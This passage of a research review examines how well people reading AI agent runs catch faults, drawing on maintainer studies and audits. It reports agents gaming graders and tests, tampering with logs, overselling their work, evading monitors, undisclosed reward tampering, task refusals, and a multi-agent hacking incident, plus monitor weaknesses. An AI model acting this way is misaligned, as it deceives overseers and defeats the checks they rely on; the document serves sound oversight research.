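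Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people had caught the defect. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Those ratings averaged 4.14 when people caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but they were informative mainly when the researchers compared them with the same person's ratings on other tasks. A team could ask reviewers to rate their thoroughness after checking each run, and send runs with ratings unusually low for that reviewer to someone else.

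People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have revealed the defects people missed. But the pattern fits the code-review experiments, in which some flaws took time to work out.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and catch rates before and after a visible failure were about the same overall, so this finding needs a larger test. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen the results of their first three solutions. Practice may explain some of that rise, but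 the rise is still a reason to tell reviewers about the defects they missed.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had 917 students repair faulty AI-written code. It can't show how well people detect faults unaided, because the students knew from failing tests that something was wrong.

### Does the record add anything to the product?

None of these experiments compared a group given only the finished product with a group also given its full, unedited record. Wu and colleagues came closest, but they gave people a reorganized version of the record and let them rerun individual steps.

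*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs. A person with ten minutes to review the record might not find it either. When Zhang and colleagues went through 96 web-agent runs, only about a quarter of the steps had any bearing on the answer.

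Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of reviewing with and without the record, but they used copies of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as reviewers instead of people. They counted how many of 882 known problems the copies found in 339 code changes written by agents. The same model had produced the list of problems by comparing each change with a reference solution, so the list may favour problems that this model tends to notice. But a similar method recovered 81% of the comments that human reviewers had made on 100 pull requests, so the list is probably a reasonable stand-in for what people would object to.

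Reviewers found 23.0% of the problems from the code change alone and 25.9% when they also had the full trajectory, but they opened only about 10% of the trajectory's text. Four ways of selecting or reorganizing the trajectory did better, raising the share found by 4 to 7 percentage points over the code change alone. In the most successful one, which reached 30.4%, the reviewer turned the trajectory into a list of questions, each tied to an event in the log and a place in the code, and then tested them. For the 51 problems that explained why a change had failed the benchmark's own tests, the share rose from 22.9% to 40.4%.

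One example involved FastAPI, a tool for building web services. In the log, a test failed because the agent's code applied the wrong one of two conflicting settings. The agent fixed this, and all 11 tests in the group passed. The reviewer's list of questions included whether the fix would still work when one group of web addresses was nested inside another. The reviewer tried a nested case, and the fix failed. A person could do something similar by searching the log for tests that failed and later passed, then trying a slightly different case.

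However, the reviewers who had the trajectory also saw the user's request, which the reviewers who had only the code did not. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for. People who review an agent's work normally already know the request, so the record might help them less.

The study also didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether the extra findings came with more mistaken ones. And the record seems to distract reviewers from some problems. In one set-up, reviewers who worked from the list of questions found 58 problems that the code-only reviewers missed, but they missed 28 that the code-only reviewers found.

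## Agent code that passes its tests, judged by project maintainers

The closest measurements of added detections come from giving the same code changes to an automated grader and to people who know the project. In open-source software, those people are the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so they may refuse a change that works but is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Such a change has a fault, as the term is used here, because the person who asked for it objects to it.

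### An early sample of fifteen changes

In August 2025, METR published a small comparison using an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source libraries, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The developers had also written tests for each task, which the agent did not see. The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

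METR's staff then picked one attempt per task at random and had time to review 15 of them. They checked each attempt for five kinds of problem and counted it as ready to merge only if it had none. No attempt qualified, including the four that had passed their tests.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
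| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four changes, so 25% there is one change. Finding none of the four ready to merge also doesn't rule out a much higher rate. If half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, four picked at random would all fall short one time in sixteen.

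A formatting tool would have caught some of these problems, so human review adds fewer detections for a team that already runs one. But each of the 15 changes had at least three of the five problems, so a team that ran a formatter and didn't care about extra tests would still have found something else wrong with each.

METR estimated that repairing a change that had passed its tests would take a person 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 minutes. The 26-minute average is about a third of the average time the original developers took to do the tasks. METR's staff made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human version.

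In the 15-minute case, the agent wrote a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The function behaved just like the human version, but it reimplemented a step that an existing library function already handled and included redundant input checks. Someone who knows the library would probably notice this quickly, but a reviewer unfamiliar with it could read every line and see nothing wrong.

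Another change that passed its tests was a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty slots and returned the list at the end, while the human version did neither. The tests covered neither difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was right. Reading the code gave the reviewer a useful question for the person who had requested the function, though not yet a confirmed fault.

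### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which real maintainers reviewed the code. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The models wrote the code to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from twelve Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. The study covered 95 of those issues and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: four versions of Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

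The maintainers reviewed 296 agent changes, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They worked in GitHub, as they do in ordinary reviews, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. They also gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. Some maintainers object to any code written by AI, so blinding matters. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting suspected "AI slop". The reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me", and most maintainers gave none. METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might guess the source from the style or recognise a human fix that the project had merged years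 before.

Each maintainer could see several attempts at the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient as they went along. METR scheduled the attempts in separate waves and found no sign of either effect.

### Adjusting for noise

Maintainers disagree with each other, and with their own earlier decisions, so some of their rejections will be noise. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

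METR used that figure to rescale the results for each model:

1. Take the share of all the model's attempts that maintainers accepted, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection.
2. Divide that share by 0.68. A raw acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%, because the model did half as well as the human changes.
3. Divide the model's test pass rate by the human changes' pass rate. All the human changes passed, so the model's rate stays the same.
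4. Subtract the adjusted acceptance rate from the test pass rate.

The average gap was 24.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. Without the adjustment it was 34.9. The two gaps together reveal the underlying averages. If T is the test pass rate and M the raw acceptance rate, then

T − M = 34.9

T − M/0.68 = 24.2

so M is about 23% and T about 58%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR's own summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes even after adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives the share rejected as between half and two-thirds, which matches the unadjusted figures.

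In effect, the adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of sound changes, whoever wrote them, and all unsound ones. On that assumption, about 154 of the 265 test-passing changes were sound, and maintainers wrongly rejected 49 of them. They also rejected the 111 unsound changes, so about seven in ten of their rejections caught unsound changes that the tests had missed.

That would be a very high yield, but the model assumes that maintainers never accept unsound changes, and they probably accept some. If they accept one in ten of the unsound changes, only about 51% of the test-passing changes were sound, rather than 58%.

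The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. A plausible range is 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. If maintainers recognised some of the human fixes and approved them less critically, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

The gap also varied widely between projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so these data can't distinguish a project's strict standards from a maintainer's own strictness.

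### Taste and broken function

METR recorded whether each rejection was mainly because the change did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The mix of reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing changes functionally wrong. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models now had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

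Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that the quality rejections probably reflect maintainers' personal opinions about style. Maintainers' ratings of the human changes give this some support. They rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the ones they rejected must have been close to mergeable.

To check whether agents' changes were also near misses, METR lowered the bar and counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way there, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so quibbles over the last few details could explain about a third of it. In the remaining cases, maintainers thought the code needed more than finishing touches.

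A complaint about quality can also concern a real defect that hasn't caused trouble yet. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built with open-source maintainers. The agent had to route all of a program's warnings through one new function, which currently prints them to the error stream. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly.

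The output is identical today, so a test of the output passes. If someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Having one function was presumably meant to prevent that sort of problem. A maintainer who rejects the change is protecting the purpose of the request, rather than objecting to a matter of taste such as a variable's name.

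Maintainers in the benchmark label each criterion as a blocker, which would stop them from merging, or a non-blocker, such as a preference about readability. People who review agent runs would also benefit from asking whether they would refuse the work over a given problem, because that question is easier to answer consistently than whether the code is good.

### Could better tests have found the same faults?

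Ritter also suggested that some rejections point to insufficient tests. If so, a team could find those faults with better tests instead of a maintainer. A project called SWE-ABS wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that of 11,041 agent changes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones, so the original tests missed many functional faults. Nobody has checked how many of those 2,184 changes a maintainer would have caught.

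Stronger tests also contain mistakes. Before running the main comparison, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests depended on details of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests, but some problems of this kind remained. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) re-examined 90 changes to the web framework Django. AI agents applied a set of rules, and its researchers checked the results.

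Of 60 changes that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, eight were correct. Seven of these eight had failed over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and the other had failed because the test was broken. Of 30 changes that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong because each mishandled an input that no test used.

Three in 30 is a rough estimate, but it suggests that careful reading finds functional faults that improved tests miss. But the researchers found these faults by working out specific inputs that broke the code, which takes more than a quick look.

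Teams can also turn maintainers' objections into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took constraints from maintainers' past reviews and wrote a test for each. Many agent repairs that passed the functional tests broke these constraints. A person may therefore be needed to raise an objection at first, but not to repeat it once a test covers it.

The time needed to write good criteria limits the use of this approach. Lu and colleagues report that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in their benchmark. In 40 hours, a reader could review 240 changes at ten minutes each. Writing a check makes sense for recurring objections, but having someone read the change takes less time when an objection is likely to arise only once.

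### Faults that maintainers accept

Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged. Most of the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they were no evidence that the fixes made the code faster. A simple automated check can reveal this by running the new tests on the old code. The FrontierCode benchmark runs this check on bug fixes and requires the new tests to fail.

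In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and 5,044 merged human changes from the same projects. The agent changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed one, about 15% of agent changes would.

Some of this difference may not reflect quality. The same agent wrote about 70% of the later fixes to agent changes, and people may fix more small problems when an agent can do it for them. Maintainers may also have accepted many of these changes after little or no review, since fewer than half of the merged pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' data had a reviewer. The figures show that accepted changes contain faults, but not how many of those faults a careful maintainer would have let through.

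### Conditions that could change the result

The maintainers in METR's March study could not run the automated tests and style checks their projects normally use. METR told them the changes had passed tests, but a style checker might have flagged some of the quality problems before anyone read the code. But METR also made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in every passing change in the August study.

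The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. This potential for improvement matters more for forecasting AI progress than for deciding whether to accept an agent's first submission, which depends on what is wrong with the code as it stands.

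Neither study tested brief review of whole outputs. The August reviewers followed a five-part rubric and had the human solution for comparison. The March reviewers judged whole changes as they usually would, without a rubric for the decision itself, but they were not told to be quick. METR recorded how long each review took but did not publish the times.

The reviews may well have been short. The human fixes in the March study averaged only 17 changed lines, which the students in Akinola and Osofisan's experiment would have reviewed in five or six minutes. At the same pace, the average human change in the August study, which was over 500 lines, would have taken more than two hours. A maintainer's ability to judge a 17-line fix is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone can review a large change in ten minutes. Maintainers also know their projects far better than most people who review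 agents' work.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

All the models in METR's studies are now well out of date. The March study also offers only weak evidence on whether the gap between test pass rates and acceptance was growing. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error.

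The closest comparison that covers 2026 models uses AI judges instead of maintainers. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects. For each model, it reports the share of attempts that pass all the functional tests and the share that also meet standards for code quality, unnecessary code and the project's conventions. Two language models judge quality against an expert's solution, with pass marks that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers.

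| Model | Passed functional tests | Also met quality standards | Share of passing work that met them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |

When their work passes the tests, the newer models in each family fail the quality standards less often than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did, but they still fail them 31% to 44% of the time. Progress isn't steady, since Opus 5 passed the tests far more often than Opus 4.8, but a smaller share of its passing work met the quality standards. These percentages can't be compared with METR's because the tasks and judges differ. They also come from structured checks, so they suggest that problems remain for a human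 reader to find, but not that the reader would find them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The top model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Any change that failed a blocking criterion scored zero. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, and a good contributor would fix both. A reviewer who knows the project might think to check the second part, but can't see the omission from the diff alone, because the diff doesn't include the lines that still need changing.

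METR suspects that the same lesson applies to benchmarks of other work, such as GDPval-AA and UpBench, but did not test this. With code, METR could measure how often reviewers reject acceptable work because projects keep a public record of the human changes they accepted. A team that reviews agents' reports or spreadsheets could create its own baseline by mixing in some that colleagues wrote and the team had already accepted, without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

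## Audits of samples of agent runs

The maintainers in METR's study read every change. An organisation that runs thousands of agents can't do that, so its staff read a sample of the records. Several organisations have published what they found this way. Their readers worked with whole trajectories and often began without a list of questions, as in holistic inspection. The audits are evidence of what people can find in a run, but they don't report how long each reading took, so they don't show what a reader can find in ten minutes.

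An audit may aim to discover a kind of fault or to estimate how often it occurs. One clear case is enough to show that the fault exists. Estimating its frequency requires randomly chosen runs, a consistent definition of the fault and some idea of how many cases reviewers miss. Published audits have discovered many kinds of fault, but few of their percentages are good estimates of how often agents go wrong.

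### Failures that hid a different problem

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a string hidden in a practice computer system. Each model tried each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. Staff read a sample of failed runs from ten of the tasks, looking especially for signs of bugs or of models performing below their ability.

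UK AISI staff noticed that some models were refusing to do the tasks. The pass rate didn't show this, because a refusal counts as a failure like any other. Once the staff knew to look for refusals, they could measure them with simple programs. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether this model could solve the tasks it had refused.

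Staff found the problem by reading runs, but the 30% figure came from the programs. UK AISI says its manual review would have benefited from a tighter protocol, which could include choosing runs in a way that lets reviewers estimate limits on how common each feature is. The staff also started with failed runs, and reading those could not have revealed runs that passed when they should have failed. This fault was unusually easy to find, since someone who opened five of that model's runs at random would have had an 83% chance of seeing at least one of these refusals.

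Failed runs can also expose a faulty test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They used what they saw to write instructions for AI judges to assess whether each run deserved to pass, then checked the suspect tasks by hand.

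Half of the 50 tasks had errors. The official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had mistakes in another eight. When the researchers removed these tasks and recalculated the scores of 13 agents, the average chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

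The researchers learned afterwards that another group had already reported many of the same errors, which makes the finding more credible. The corrected score may still be off, because a search that starts from surprising failures is better at finding tasks where good work fails than tasks where bad work passes.

Some of the simulated customers pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also showed that two models with roughly equal scores differed about fourfold in how often they gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

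### Passing runs that had not done the task

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for runs in which the agent had passed by cheating. CAISI had too many logs to read by hand, so it searched them first with AI tools. People then checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

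Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 4.8% of all logs from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, and in 0.3% of all logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in METR's March study, agents had looked up the real fix in 0.1% of logs and worked around the tests in 0.2%. The automated grader had passed all of these runs, so the audit caught cheating that the grader had missed.

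The SWE-bench percentages are based on very few flaggedahead runs. CAISI had 2,490 logs, one attempt by each of five models at 498 tasks, and found two cases of looking up the fix, both by OpenAI's o3, and five of working around the tests, all by o4-mini. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks, so the 4.8% depends heavily on how many of the 15 tasks had a loophole. Closing those few loopholes could lower it sharply without any change to the agents.

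The human check guarded against false alarms in these figures, but it could not reveal cases the AI readers had missed, so CAISI presents the percentages as lower bounds.

UK AISI now reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) states that, as far as the institute knows, no model has cheated successfully in the reported results. However, reviewers can only rule out cheating they would recognise.

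For the same publication, UK AISI used an AI reader to count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports a sample of 475 runs for each of five models. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. UK AISI estimated how many attempts the AI reader missed by testing it on cases that people had found. That test can't measure how often the reader misses kinds of cheating that people also overlook.

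Questioning the agents could not replace examining the runs. When UK AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

### A right answer from the wrong method

In fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, described in *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group.

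The agent's numbers fell within the allowed margin, so the automated check would have passed the run. When the researchers reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average. For example, if five flies moved at 9, 10, 10, 11 and 15 millimetres per second, the average would be 11, and an agent that measured only the fourth fly would get the right answer. The same method would probably give a wrong answer for the next group of flies.

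Here the reader clearly caught a fault that other checks had missed. Finding it required the trajectory and an understanding of why biologists measure each fly separately. Once someone has seen this fault, it is easy to test for automatically, for instance with data in which no single fly resembles the average.

The lead researcher also used a much quicker check, which takes a few seconds. In a task about how flies walk, he looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. If the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This is close to the glance that radiologists give a mammogram. But some errors leave the plot looking normal. For example, one programming language may number video frames from 0 and another from 1. An agent that forgets this will attach every label to the wrong frame, but the lines will still alternate.

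Reading the full record is much slower. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer what was meant to be a simple geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes.

### Poor processes behind passing tests

In *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reported that agents had worked badly in 122 of the 1,136 runs that passed the tests (10.7%). The runs came from eight models working on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This project is unrelated to the AI readers of the same name described earlier.

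The researchers' software produced that number without anyone reading the runs. It combined at least five passing runs of each task into a map of known routes to a solution. It then scored each of the other runs on how well it matched the map and on whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. Passing runs that scored below a fixed cutoff counted as "lucky passes", which the software sorted into five types.

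| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run with no checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The fourth type shouldn't count as a deficient process, and excluding its 15 runs lowers the share to 9.4%. The partial fixes are the most likely to be problems in the final change, and a reviewer who confirmed them would detect additional faults. With the other types, the final change may be good, and many people who asked for a bug fix would not mind that the agent got there clumsily.

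Five software engineers and two AI models checked the software's labels, such as "exploring" or "testing", for 200 individual steps. The labels matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. This supports the step labels but not the verdicts on whole runs, which also depend on where the researchers put the cutoff. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, and ten tasks accounted for 63% of them, so the 10.7% average may not hold for other collections of runs. A person could test the classification by reading randomly selected runs from just above and just below the cutoff, without knowing which side each run came from.

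### Following up odd scores and keywords

METR needed examples of misbehaviour to test its automated monitors, so it built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand. They judged 1,014 to be harmless and found a behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR had prompted the models to misbehave in 1,505 of those, and the behaviour arose without prompting in the remaining 171.

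METR found these 171 by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having AI models pick out likely cases, rather than by opening runs at random. An anomalous score is a good lead because an agent that games the scoring can get a result that honest work is unlikely to produce. People reviewed each case of reward hacking before METR included it in the dataset, which has 103 unprompted examples.

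This is an efficient way to collect examples, but it gives little indication of how common they are. An agent that cheated but got an ordinary score and used none of the keywords could easily go unnoticed. METR warns that the number of runs with each label is not a meaningful measure of how often the behaviour occurs.

METR presumes that 8,229 of the runs nobody reviewed are harmless, but it estimates from the reviewed runs that 6% of these labels are wrong. That would mean about 490 mislabelled runs, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases that people confirmed. Even at a 2% error rate, the unreviewed runs would contain about as many cases as people confirmed. Many of these may be mild, and the estimate is uncertain, but thousands of runs marked harmless are not evidence that agents almost always behave well.

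### Sessions with real users

Most of these audits examined benchmark runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions of coding agents working with real users, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the work of Transluce's own staff. It reports on two behaviours. In "overselling", the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In "monitor evasion", it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

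The staff chose these two behaviours after reading individual sessions. They then wrote detailed instructions for an AI judge, ran it on 100 random sessions, and revised the instructions after spot-checking the cases it had rated severe. They also compared its verdicts with their own labels for a small set of sessions. Staff used a second model to challenge each severe verdict and reviewed the disagreements. The judge then scored all the sessions.

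| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe cases | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe cases | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if the agent's behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Overselling was about nineteen times as common under the broad definition as under the severe one, so the same data could be described as showing that agents oversell "in 2% of sessions" or "in a third of sessions".

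The rates also depend on whose sessions are sampled. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in the public data, almost half. Excluding this user would lower the rate to just over 1%, unless they also contributed a large share of the sessions. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions involved no review, so the agents had nothing to evade. The rate must be higher than 1.9% among sessions where an agent did have a check to evade.

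Ordinary structured checks are poorly suited to catching these faults. A test can't fail if the agent has turned it off, and a false claim in the closing message doesn't affect whether the code runs. The transcript often shows both. But Transluce found omissions much harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because a reader has to read the entire transcript to confirm that something never happened. It decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

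The staff also couldn't always tell from the transcripts how serious a case was. Without the full codebase, they often couldn't judge how much a skipped test mattered. Some users saw the agent bypass a check and gave it more work, so they may not have objected. The person who asked for the work would know at once whether they objected, which is an advantage of having people inspect their own runs.

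### Reading 25 flagged runs

A short reading can correct a published number, as in a 2024 online forum comment about a paper on whether a language model would tamper with its own reward. The commenter picked out the 48 of 32,768 runs in which the reward suggested tampering, read them in order, and stopped after 25 out of boredom.

In 14 of them, the model seemed to have malign motives, though it might still have told the user what it had done. Only six were relatively clear cases where the model had malign motives and didn't tell the user about the change. Many of the rest had confused but fairly innocent explanations, such as changing the reward to work out the right answer. If the other 23 runs were similar, the rates would be as follows.

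| What counts as a case | Share of the 25 runs read | Estimated cases among the 48 | Rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward suggests tampering | 100% | 48 | 1 in 680 |
| Motive seems malign | 56% | 27 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Clearly malign and not disclosed | 24% | 12 | 1 in 2,800 |

The commenter advised readers to halve or quarter the paper's figures, but noted that this barely changed its overall conclusion. A few hours of reading can evidently change such an estimate more than thousands of extra runs, because the extra runs would have repeated the same misclassification.

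The correction is rough because the commenter did not choose the 25 runs at random and left the other 23 unread. Anywhere from 6 to 29 of the 48 could have met the strictest definition. It is also much easier to establish whether the model told the user about the change than whether its motives were malign. One of the paper's authors argued that training had taught the model to invent plausible excuses, and the commenter found this more likely after looking at a few more examples. If the author is right, some of the explanations that seemed innocent were not.

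### An investigation with too much to read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the records. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report, which says three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on July 7 to 13.

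About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, while three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days. There were also the agents' transcripts to read. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI readers. The online discussion of the report quotes their estimate that the AI use would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices.

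The records helped explain why the agents acted as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for days to make the evaluation's scoring program accept cheats, and had tried to tamper with logs. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people, although someone who knew only about the tampering could easily have assumed they were. The investigators also found an agent that had recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

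These conclusions rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. In UK AISI's cheating study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. The logs may also be unreliable, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A reader who checks an agent's claims against the tool outputs usually treats the outputs as fact, which is unsafe if the agent can alter the record.

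The investigators also caught a mistake by one of their AI readers. An agent had proposed a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators called the account substantially misleading. They asked a second AI reader to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad. The investigators saw no specific evidence that either reader was being deliberately misleading. But the second opinion would have made the account worse if nobody had known the original record.

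The investigators also could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. Commenters on the report objected that the investigators could look at only one week and a fixed set of questions, and so could not tell whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### Examples that the public did not see

An outside reader usually sees only the cases an organisation chooses to share. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

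METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since describing a weakness in a monitor can help someone exploit it. Whatever the reason, people who read only the published examples see a targeted sample chosen by the publisher.

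*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes how the company selects agent runs for human review. An automated monitor covers roughly half of the text that the agents process, a second stage removes false positives, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, which would take just over eight hours at ten minutes each. Because the researchers read runs that the monitor has flagged, they have almost no chance of discovering faults that it misses. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

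### From confirmed cases to a rate

Suppose a team searches 10,000 runs for suspicious words, reads the 200 runs that match, and confirms a fault in 60. The 30% fault rate among those 200 runs measures how well the search terms work. It does not measure how common faults are across all the runs, because the team read only runs that looked suspicious. The team can conclude only that at least 0.6% of the 10,000 runs have a fault, since the runs it did not read may have faults too.

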